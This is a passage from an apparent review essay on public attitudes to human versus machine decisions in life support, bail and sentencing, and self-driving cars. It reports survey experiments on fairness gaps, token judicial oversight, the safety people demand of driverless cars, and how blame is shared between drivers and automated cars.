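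Among 628 English speakers, approval of turning off life support was 0.76 points higher when a human decided than when a machine did. Among 301 Czech speakers, the gap was 0.52 points. But when the decision was to keep the patient, Andy, alive, people approved of the human and the machine about equally. If people objected to machines making life-and-death decisions in general, they should have approved less of the machine in both cases. One possible explanation is reversibility, since a human can still reconsider if a machine keeps Andy alive.

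In further experiments, one party recommended turning off life support and another reviewed the case and decided. Approval was highest when both were human, lower when an AI made the recommendation and a human doctor decided, and lowest when both were machines. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose such a hybrid procedure for a child's surgery, but they were comparing it with a doctor or a computer acting alone, whereas each of Laakasuo and colleagues' respondents saw only one team.

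Another 1,089 people read that the human or robot doctor was either highly competent or prone to mistakes. When both were highly competent, people approved about equally of their turning off life support. This suggests that people had originally objected to the robot partly because they doubted its ability, including its prediction that Andy would not wake up. But they now approved of the human 0.47 points more than the robot for keeping Andy alive. Trust in technical ability alone makes it hard to explain why the gap moved from one decision to the other.

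Laakasuo and colleagues also varied an AI's past accuracy between 77 and 97 per cent, and whether it could explain how it reached its decision to turn off life support. Higher accuracy and the ability to explain each raised approval slightly. They estimated that about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy would make up for a lack of explanation. The experiment had no human doctor for comparison, so it does not show whether greater accuracy would raise approval of an AI to the level of a human doctor.

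A patient's request to die may also make people more willing to accept a machine's part in ending a life, but a separate experiment provides only weak evidence for this. In it, 830 people read about a conscious, terminally ill patient who repeatedly asked to die. Averaged over four ways of responding to the request, approval was 0.43 points higher for a human doctor than for a robot. For withdrawing treatment, the case closest to Andy's, the gap was 0.29 points and not significant. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's autonomy may explain this, but the gap did not differ significantly between the four responses.

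## Sentencing and bail: whether a human judge's final say restores fairness

A patient can usually refuse treatment by a machine, but a defendant has to accept what the court decides. Courts therefore have a particular reason to care about procedural fairness, which is how fair people think the decision process is, whatever the result. Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. People also accept decisions more readily when they have had a chance to speak and heard the reasons.

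Algorithms already recommend criminal sentences in some US states, but judges still decide. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people considered the procedure less fair if an algorithm decided alone, and called the difference the human–AI fairness gap.

### Refunds, bail and manslaughter

In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one story, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asks for bail. In the third, he has robbed a bank, a teller has died of a heart attack after seeing his gun, and he faces between 5 and 15 years in prison for manslaughter. John always loses, getting no refund, no bail or the maximum sentence.

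The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. The descriptions of the human and the algorithm matched closely, unlike those of the committee and the computer in Bigman and Gray's parole vignette. In the bail story, for example, both the judge and the algorithm could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy".

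Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. The gaps in the table come from unrounded averages.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap averaged 0.47 points across the three stories. It was largest for the sentence, where the stakes are highest and the judge has to weigh character and blame, but the three gaps did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that human judges have no special advantage in such cases, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The data are compatible with a gap for sentencing anywhere from 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger than the gap for refunds.

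Respondents rated the algorithm that gave John the longest possible sentence as fairer than the human who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, whoever the arbitrator is.

A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people to test whether these safeguards help less when a machine provides them. A hearing added 0.36 points for the judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, while an interpretable decision added 0.34 and 0.26. Neither difference was significant, so people did not seem to think a hearing before a machine was pointless. The overall gap between the judge and the algorithm was 0.58 points.

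Chen and colleagues argue that courts could close the gap by giving people more safeguards when an algorithm decides, an approach they call "algorithmic offsetting". The next table shows roughly how this would work for bail, assuming that the effects of the two safeguards can be added together.

| Who decides on bail | No hearing, not interpretable | Hearing and interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4.42 | 5.12 |
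| Algorithm | 3.95 | 4.43 |

People rate an algorithm with both safeguards as fair as a judge with neither, but they rate a judge with both about 0.7 points higher. Adding safeguards to the algorithm therefore closes the gap only where the human procedure has weaker ones. That may be common, since many human decisions are made without a hearing, and hearings before a machine could be cheaper.

People can exploit what they learn about how an interpretable algorithm works. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reckless driver who paints her car black because the algorithm fines flashy cars more heavily. They also warn that a government could use offsetting to deceive people, by holding long hearings that never change the result or giving soothing but false explanations.

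### Accuracy, thoroughness and having a voice

Chen and colleagues also asked the bail respondents whether the decider had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, how often it would be correct, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to put his arguments. They then used mediation analysis, which Bigman and Gray had applied to perceived mind, to estimate how much of the gap each belief accounted for.

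Accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and thoroughness for 27 per cent. Understanding John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and having a voice for only 2 per cent. About 30 per cent remained unexplained.

Respondents may have cared a great deal about John's chance to speak, even though beliefs about it explain only 2 per cent of the gap. A belief can explain the gap only if it differs between the judge and the algorithm, and respondents may have thought John had about the same chance with either. The positive effect of a hearing fits this explanation, although a hearing also gives the decider more information, which could make the decision seem more accurate.

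If doubts about accuracy cause much of the gap, better algorithms could shrink it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, who studied policing and public administration, also found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained differences in fairness ratings. But Chen and colleagues' respondents, like Bigman and Gray's, gave their main rating first, which may have influenced their other answers. Chen and colleagues adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but not for a general dislike of computers.

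The respondents had also read that the algorithm was highly accurate, but some evidently doubted it, much as many Americans may have doubted that the two drones were equally likely to hit civilians. Evidence of a better record might persuade them in bail cases, where a court can check whether the people it released came back for trial. Nobody can check in the same way whether 15 years was the right sentence for the teller's death, so greater accuracy might narrow the gap less in sentencing.

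### A judge with the final say

The 2022 experiments left out the arrangement that courts already use, in which an algorithm advises and a judge decides. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. They ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or through a hybrid procedure.

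The researchers also varied whether the judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, both in the hybrid court and in the court without an algorithm. This detail comes from Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an abstract for a talk on an earlier version with over 4,800 observations.

Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. The hybrid procedure eliminated this gap, even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal. In the 2022 bail experiment, it took both a hearing and an interpretable decision to raise the algorithm's fairness rating by about half a point. If the gap in the later experiments was similar in size, a judge's brief review raised the rating about as much as those two safeguards together.

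A smaller experiment found a similar pattern. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to assess a legal decision after telling them that it came from a human, an AI, or both together. Participants rated the AI's decisions lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness (whether people are treated with respect), but rated the hybrid decisions similarly to the human ones. Each group had about 88 people, so the experiment would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. It supports a fairness gap between AI and human decisions, but cannot show whether human involvement closes that gap completely.

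### Why a brief review might be enough

The effect of minimal scrutiny suggests that public opinion may not ensure careful human oversight. A judge could glance at each recommendation and approve it, and the public might consider the decision as fair as one made entirely by a human. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing" because token oversight can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

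A more favourable interpretation is that people want someone to be answerable. A judge who makes the final decision can be asked to defend it, and a higher court can overturn it. This is true whether the judge spent two minutes or two hours on the case, so someone who cares mainly about answerability has little reason to rate the brief review lower. The Danish hospital experiment also suggests this, since the feature that mattered most to people was that doctors were ultimately responsible.

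Alternatively, people may assume that a judge who looks at a recommendation will notice if it is wrong. If so, a brief review reassures them even though it may not catch errors. The 2022 mediation analysis gives this explanation some support. If people rate algorithms as less fair largely because they doubt their accuracy and thoroughness, and a brief review removes the fairness gap, people probably think the review makes the decision more accurate or thorough.

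The design may also have hidden people's concern about the length of the review. Each participant judged only one court, and few people know how long a judge normally spends on a bail decision, so a brief review may have been as hard to assess as the number of entries in Hsee's music dictionary. People who saw a thorough and a brief review side by side might well prefer the thorough one. It would also help to know how participants rated a brief review in the court without an algorithm. If they were just as tolerant of it there, their tolerance has little to do with AI.

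Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some respondents that the judge has followed the algorithm's recommendation in each of a thousand cases. People who rely on the judge to catch mistakes should then lose confidence in the procedure. People who mainly want someone to be accountable should react more strongly to learning that nobody can appeal the judge's decision or discipline the judge.

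### Judges who rely on AI entirely

*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) comes close to testing the most extreme form of token oversight. In every version of the experiment, a human judge made the decision, relying on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both. The 1,800 American respondents included about 600 Black, 600 Hispanic and 600 White people. Half answered questions about bail and half about sentencing.

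Respondents picked words to describe the judge from a list that included "honesty" and "biased". Each positive word counted as +1 and each negative word as −1. Respondents also answered questions about procedural justice and legitimacy on five-point scales.

| Measure | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |
| Procedural justice | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
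| Legitimacy | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |

The judge who relied fully on AI still held office and was presumably as answerable as the others, yet scored lowest on every measure, so answerability alone does not seem to be enough. Perhaps people notice when a judge contributes nothing but do not distinguish between contributing a little and contributing a lot. They may also think a judge who hands the whole decision to a program is neglecting the job, a criticism that does not apply to an algorithm officially authorized to decide.

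The judge who combined AI with expertise scored significantly below the judge who used expertise alone. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the gap remained, depending on the measure, whereas the hybrid procedure in the 2026 experiments closed it completely. The difference in procedural justice was about 0.2 standard deviations, and Demir and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed a difference that small.

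The differences on the five-point scales are small partly because most questions were about judges in general. Reading about one judge who uses AI is unlikely to change someone's opinion of the whole profession. The word score probably better reflects how people reacted to the judge in the story.

Fine and colleagues report that people viewed AI more negatively in sentencing than in bail, but only the word score showed this difference. On that score, the judge who relied fully on AI received 2.08 for bail and 0.81 for sentencing. On the procedural justice and legitimacy scales, the effect of using AI did not differ significantly between the two decisions. The researchers also recruited separate groups for the two surveys, so the comparison between bail and sentencing is not randomised. Like the 2022 experiments, this study gives only weak evidence that people object more to AI in sentencing.

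### Black, Hispanic and White respondents

Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84 per cent of Black adults said that the courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone who expects courts to treat them badly might welcome an algorithm as a check on a biased judge, or fear that it was trained on biased decisions.

In the 2026 experiments, the hybrid procedure, in which a judge reviewed the algorithm's decision, closed the fairness gap with the human court completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The earlier version of the research had found that Black participants saw less difference in fairness between the human court and the fully automated one than White participants did.

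Fine and colleagues' procedural justice ratings show a similar pattern.

| Respondents | Decision | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bail | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Black | Sentencing | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Hispanic | Bail | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Hispanic | Sentencing | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| White | Bail | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| White | Sentencing | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

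Adding AI to a judge's expertise lowered the average rating across bail and sentencing by about 0.2 points among Black respondents and hardly at all among White respondents. This difference is only suggestive, because the overall test for whether the effect of AI differed by race fell just short of significance. Black respondents' ratings are also hard to interpret. For bail, they gave the judge who relied fully on AI the lowest score in the table, but for sentencing they rated that judge above the one who combined AI with expertise.

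Fine and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than other participants did. The table does not support this for a judge who combines AI with expertise, because Black and White respondents rated that judge about the same. Black respondents' higher average comes from their ratings of the judge who used expertise alone and, in sentencing, the judge who relied fully on AI.

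Black respondents gave high ratings to the judge who used expertise alone, so distrust of judges is a weak explanation for why a judge's review reassures Black liberals less. They may instead expect the algorithm to be biased and doubt that a judge will notice. Several of Fine and colleagues' respondents wrote that AI would pick up bias from its data or its programmers, though the researchers did not report these comments by race.

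People also trusted AI more when they thought judges trusted it. Each additional point of trust that respondents attributed to judges was associated with an increase in their own trust of 0.38 points among White respondents and 0.65 points among Black respondents. Fine and colleagues infer that endorsement by judges could increase public trust. It may also be that people who trust AI assume that judges do too.

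### Jurors who hear from a judge and an AI

One of Fine and colleagues' respondents objected that AI cannot take mitigating circumstances into account. An earlier experiment suggested that such concerns affect trust. For *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, researchers asked 608 Americans to imagine that a human or an algorithmic judge would handle their divorce, which was simple, technically complicated or emotionally complicated. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) report in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* that these participants trusted the human judge more, and trusted the algorithm even less when their imagined partner had mental health problems.

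Watamura and colleagues expected the same in criminal trials. In Japan, citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together. The researchers ran two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 people, and asked participants to act as jurors in a murder case. A veteran judge and an AI trained on case law had the same information but always disagreed, with one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence.

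In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either to escape his violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. Jurors chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

| Experiment | Mitigating circumstances | No mitigating circumstances |
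|---|---|---|
| Killing of a husband | 3.43 | 5.20 |
| Killing of a mother | 3.64 | 5.98 |

The circumstances made a large difference, but it did not matter significantly whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison. Jurors also did not favour the judge more when there were mitigating circumstances. The reanalysis *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* compares the sizes of these effects as well as their significance.

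Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors gave the judge and the AI equal weight, but the result would have been the same if jurors had ignored both, because the two recommendations always pointed in opposite directions and no group decided without them. The experiment could also have missed a preference for the judge of less than about 0.4 points on the scale. The researchers excluded about half of each sample for failing attention checks, which left 787 and 860 people.

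Watamura and colleagues describe another Japanese experiment, by Hayashi and co-authors, that makes it less likely that jurors ignored the AI. Participants sentencing a defendant for robbery and murder followed recommendations from both human experts and an AI, but followed the human experts more when they wanted a heavier sentence in more crucial decisions. The AI was only an adviser in all these trials, so jurors who are willing to listen to it might still object to an AI that passes the sentence itself.

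## Driving: how safe a car must be, and who is blamed when control is shared

Police and insurers count car crashes, so researchers can ask people how safe a driverless car would have to be and compare the answers with the cars' actual records. They can't do the same for criminal sentencing, because courts can't count how many of their sentences were too long. People also look for someone to blame after a crash, and blame is harder to assign when a person and a machine share the driving.

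### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, estimated from a survey of 499 people in China that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The researchers never asked anyone for such a figure. They calculated it from people's willingness to accept different risks of death, using a method that Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, set out in detail:

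1. Each person is randomly assigned to judge either human-driven or self-driving cars. Both groups read statistics on road deaths. The second group also reads that self-driving vehicles will provide daily transport in the future.
2. Everyone rates eight levels of risk, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. The possible answers are "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".
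3. For each group, the researchers plot the share who chose one of the last two answers against the level of risk, and fit a curve. The share falls by about the same number of percentage points each time the risk rises tenfold.
4. They pick a level of acceptance, find the risk at which each curve reaches it, and divide one risk by the other.

Half the Chinese respondents accepted human-driven cars at a risk of 2.1 deaths a year per million people, but self-driving cars only at 0.5. The accepted risk was thus 4.2 times as high for human-driven cars. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30 to 80 per cent of respondents, it was 4.7 times as high.

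The method assumes that both groups mean the same thing by "easy to accept". Nobody judged both kinds of car, so the ratio does not represent any one person's opinion. A modest difference of opinion can also produce a large ratio. Suppose acceptance falls by 15 points each time the risk rises tenfold, and is 10 points lower for self-driving cars at every level of risk. The ratio is then 10^(10/15), or 4.6. If the gap were 5 points, the ratio would be 2.2.

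People tolerate far more risk on the road than they say they would accept. China's road death rate was about 188 per million, roughly 90 times the risk that half the respondents would accept from human-driven cars, yet people use the roads every day. The ratio between the risks they would accept from self-driving and human-driven cars is still meaningful if they understate both by the same factor, but the survey can't test that.

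Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, so "four to five times" describes demands about fatal crashes better than demands about crashes in general.

They then tried to check the figure more directly by asking Korean students to rate their willingness to ride in a taxi from 1 to 10. Willingness averaged 6.12 for a taxi with a human driver and 4.64 for a self-driving taxi as safe as the average human driver. Another 120 students gave a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe an average of 5.58, which was not significantly below the human driver's score. This fits the estimate, but the researchers did not test a car that was two or three times as safe, which might have done equally well.

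Students trusted the safer taxi about as much as the human driver, but they feared it more. Their average rating for fear and dread was 5.36 for the taxi and 3.51 for the human driver.

### Believing oneself a better driver

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people how much safety they required. In the first of three studies, 1,745 Americans considered a ride with a self-driving car or with a human driver from a company such as Uber. They used a slider to set the lowest level of safety they would accept, from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver.

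Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent, an example of the better-than-average effect, in which most people think they are better than average at something. People who rated their own driving more highly required the car to be safer.

This belief can raise the safety a person demands. Suppose Anna is an exactly average driver but gives the median answer of 66 per cent. She thinks that drivers like her would have 34 accidents over a distance in which average drivers have 100.

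| Car's safety compared with the average driver | Accidents over the same distance | Real change in Anna's risk | Change Anna expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | 90 | −10% | +165% |
| 50% safer | 50 | −50% | +47% |
| 66% safer | 34 | −66% | None |
| 90% safer | 10 | −90% | −71% |

Every car in the table would make Anna safer, but she expects the first two to make her less safe. If she cares only about safety, she will want a car at least 66 per cent safer than the average driver. Algorithm aversion can raise her demand further. If she also needs a machine to be twice as safe as a human before she trusts it equally, the car can have only 17 accidents, making it nearly six times as safe as the average driver.

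Most people can have fewer accidents than average if a few terrible drivers cause most of them. In their second study, with 896 people, Shariff and colleagues therefore asked respondents to rank their own safety among American drivers, since only half of drivers can be in the top half. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers. People again demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety, where a few enthusiasts would ride in almost any self-driving car.

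The answer scale in that study was confusing, though. Respondents had to say what percentage of drivers the car must outperform, but the top of the scale read "Only if it were 100% safe". That answer could mean either that the car must be as good as the country's best driver or that it must never crash.

### Trying to correct the belief

In the third study, with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct respondents' inflated opinions of their own driving. Half read an explanation of the better-than-average effect that used driving as one example. On average, this half ranked themselves safer than 61 per cent of drivers, compared with 73 per cent for the other half.

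The explanation also lowered the level of safety people required of a human driver, but it made no significant difference to what they required of a self-driving car. On average across the whole study, people wanted the car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and the human to be safer than 68 per cent.

This weakens the explanation that Anna illustrates. If people set their demands by comparing the car with themselves, they should have demanded less once they thought less of their own driving. The link in the first two studies may partly reflect how people use sliders, since someone who picks a high number for one question may do so for the next. Other people may want a machine to be nearly perfect, whatever they think of their own driving. The researchers did not try to correct algorithm aversion itself.

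Demanding very high safety from self-driving cars can lead to more deaths if it delays a technology that is already safer than human drivers. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that introducing the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until they are nearly perfect. That benefit depends on people being willing to ride in them.

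### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In December 2024, the research company DG Cities used this benchmark in a survey of 1,000 people in the UK, which Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*.

| Car compared with a careful and competent driver | Would use it |
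|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The share of people who would use the car rises most when it becomes as safe as the human driver, and more than a third would use it without any safety advantage. These respondents seem much less demanding than the Americans, only 11 per cent of whom would ride in a car that was 10 per cent safer. However, a careful and competent driver is presumably safer than an average one. The format may also matter, because "slightly safer" sounds like a clear improvement, while 10 on a scale that runs to 100 looks small.

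People also disagree about what the British benchmark of "careful and competent" driving means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants thought the standard of an average driver was too low, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it was higher. The share who considered it reasonable rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. One participant thought half of all drivers already met it, while others wanted it to mean the top 5 per cent. Survey respondents who accept a car that is "as safe" may therefore have very different levels of safety in mind.

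Many people also underestimate how dangerous human driving is. Respondents to a DG Cities survey guessed, on average, that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711.

Fairly small safety benefits seem enough to win support for self-driving vehicles as a policy. Suraci reports that in a second DG Cities survey, from February 2025, support for their widespread introduction almost doubled with the prospect of a 10 per cent cut in deaths and serious injuries, compared with no change. TransportXtra reports that the prospect of a 5 per cent cut raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters.

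These percentages describe all road casualties, not the safety of each car. If self-driving cars made up a tenth of traffic and nothing else changed, they would need to cause half as many casualties as the cars they replaced to cut the national total by 5 per cent. People can also support allowing self-driving cars on the road without wanting to ride in one.

### People who have ridden in a robotaxi

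Most survey respondents have only imagined riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. Overall, 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable.

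Riding in a robotaxi probably reassures some people, but those who already felt comfortable were also more likely to try it. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* describes a 2024 study by the market research company J.D. Power that gives some idea of how much self-selection explains the difference in confidence. In the study, 76 per cent of robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 20 per cent of the general public who had never ridden in one and 34 per cent of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had not used them.

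The people in that last group had not chosen to ride, so their higher confidence is some evidence that seeing the cars regularly raises confidence, though residents of these cities may already have been keener on new technology. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis already in full operation, more than 76 per cent of respondents said that seeing widespread use increased their trust.

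### The cars' crash records

The best evidence on how safe self-driving cars are comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the company's own researchers analysed 56.7 million miles of driving. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists.

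*Rise of the machines*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an independent check. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo has since published figures covering 271 million miles driven up to June 2026. The next table converts the reductions into the "times as safe" measure that Liu, Yang and Xu used.

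| Data | Type of crash | Reduction | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Reportable to the police | 68% | 3.2 |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Any injury | 81% | 5.3 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% | 5.6 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% | 19 |

The last row is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Fatal crashes alone are too rare for a precise estimate.

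The comparisons involve some judgement because companies must report even trivial contact between vehicles, while human drivers often report nothing. The IIHS researchers had to estimate which crashes a person would have reported, and judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles would qualify (Carrier Management, 2026). The results also vary by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates 76 per cent lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

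Even so, for injury crashes Waymo's cars have exceeded the ratios of 2.4 and 4.0 that Liu, Wang and Vincent calculated for China and South Korea. Yet most Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Some may not know about Waymo's safety record, and others may not believe it, especially if it comes from the company. In the British workshops, participants distrusted safety information from manufacturers, and the largest group said they would trust independent certification most.

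Comfort may also depend on more than beliefs about safety. The Korean students' fear of the safer taxi suggests that a car can meet the safety standard implied by people's answers and still make them nervous.

### Blame when both drivers make a mistake

In many automated cars, unlike Waymo's driverless taxis, a person is expected to supervise the software. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied whom people blame when such a car kills a pedestrian. In their vignettes, a primary driver controls the car while a secondary driver watches and can intervene. Either driver can be a human or a machine.

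The researchers compared two kinds of crash. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver steers into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to step in. Respondents rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the results below combine the two ratings.

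When one driver wrongly overrode the other, people mostly blamed the driver who had made the mistake, whether human or machine. When one driver made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two experiments.

The machine also received less blame than it did when driving alone. These are its average ratings after a missed intervention in the second experiment:

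| Who controls the car | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine drives, human supervises | 59.5 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | 48.5 |

Part of this fall may have nothing to do with machines, because people may blame each party less when two make a mistake than they would blame a single culprit. But this can't explain why respondents blamed the human more than the machine for the same crash. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open, though they note that people tend to see a voluntary action as a better explanation for an event than a physical cause. If respondents saw the software as more like a faulty brake than a driver, they would focus on the person.

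The gap was much smaller in the most representative sample. When the researchers presented the crash as a newspaper article, the gap was 10.7 points among 375 people but only 2.6 among 2,000 people chosen to reflect the US population. It ran in the same direction in most demographic groups, but 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is a slight difference. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. The 17-point gap supports that worry much better than the 2.6-point one does. People also blame the machine less when a human shares control, which is a separate reason for concern.

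### Blaming drivers who could hardly have helped

A later experiment tested whether people blame a supervising driver less when the driver has little chance of preventing the crash. In the vignettes, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. The 250 respondents read that the driver had been paying attention, or had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by something like the car's entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

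Respondents recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take control, but still held them about 10 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, than attentive drivers. They did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, both of which scored more than 50 points below the driver. It made no difference whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had drifted off.

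This may be consistent. Many respondents argued that the driver had accepted a duty to supervise the car, and someone who neglects that duty can be at fault for being unable to act. The argument works well for a driver who was using the entertainment system, but less well for one whose mind wandered, because people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. The researchers did not tell respondents about this difficulty, and respondents might have blamed the driver less if they had known.

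Other experiments have found that people blame the machine more. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in the UK six traffic incidents (*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, 2023). Half read that an experienced driver controlled the car, and half read that an autonomous system did. Both the driver and the system were said to have an "impeccable safety record". People blamed the autonomous system more than the driver in five of the six incidents.

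The exception involved pedestrians who stepped into the road from in front of a stopped bus. The researchers suspected that people expected a human driver to anticipate this. In a second experiment, with 200 people, they varied how much warning there was. When the signs of danger were clear, such as a pedestrian facing the road and looking both ways, respondents tended to blame the human more. When there was little warning, they tended to blame the autonomous system more, perhaps because they expected a computer to react faster.

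These cars had only one driver, so the results do not contradict the finding about shared control. People may blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone, but blame the human more when that person was supposed to supervise the machine. The evidence on shared control is mixed, though. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and Du in which people blamed the automated system more than the human when only one of them had caused the crash. They caution that the wording may have affected the result, because the story called the machine's failure a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness".

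### A veto that comes too late

A supervising driver can veto the car's decisions. In sentencing, giving a judge the final say removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions, even when the judge's review was brief. The evidence that a veto reassures people about cars is less direct. Shariff and colleagues expect people to be more averse to cars that give passengers less control, and some participants in the Department for Transport workshops wanted a human operator able to intervene as a fail-safe.

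A veto is useful only if the person has time to use it. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 31 metres a second, so a driver who gets two seconds' warning has about 63 metres in which to look up, work out what is wrong and steer or brake. A driver who is theoretically able to prevent the crash may therefore have almost no chance of doing so.

Such a veto could make the public more willing to accept the car, but it could also shift blame for the car's failures onto someone who could not have prevented them. Zhang and colleagues cite Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

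None of these experiments measured how the same veto affects both acceptance and blame. Researchers could do so by describing a car that gives its driver either one second or ten seconds to take over, then asking some people whether they would allow it on the road and others whom they blame after a crash. If the amount of time changed neither answer, people would be treating the veto as a safeguard without considering whether the driver had time to use it.

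Removing the supervising driver makes it clearer who is responsible, because only the machine and the company behind it are left to blame. So a manufacturer that wants to avoid blame has a reason to keep a person at the wheel, even if that person can do little.

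## Hiring, welfare and public administration: appeals, speed and degrees of human involvement

A rejected job applicant or benefit claimant can ask someone to review the decision weeks later, whereas a driver may have two seconds to overrule a car. Researchers who study hiring, welfare and permits have therefore been able to vary the right of appeal. They have also varied how much of the work a human does, in finer steps than most studies of war, medicine, courts or roads. The stakes are mostly lower than in those fields, though a wrongly refused benefit can leave a family without money for food.

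### Six features of a hiring system

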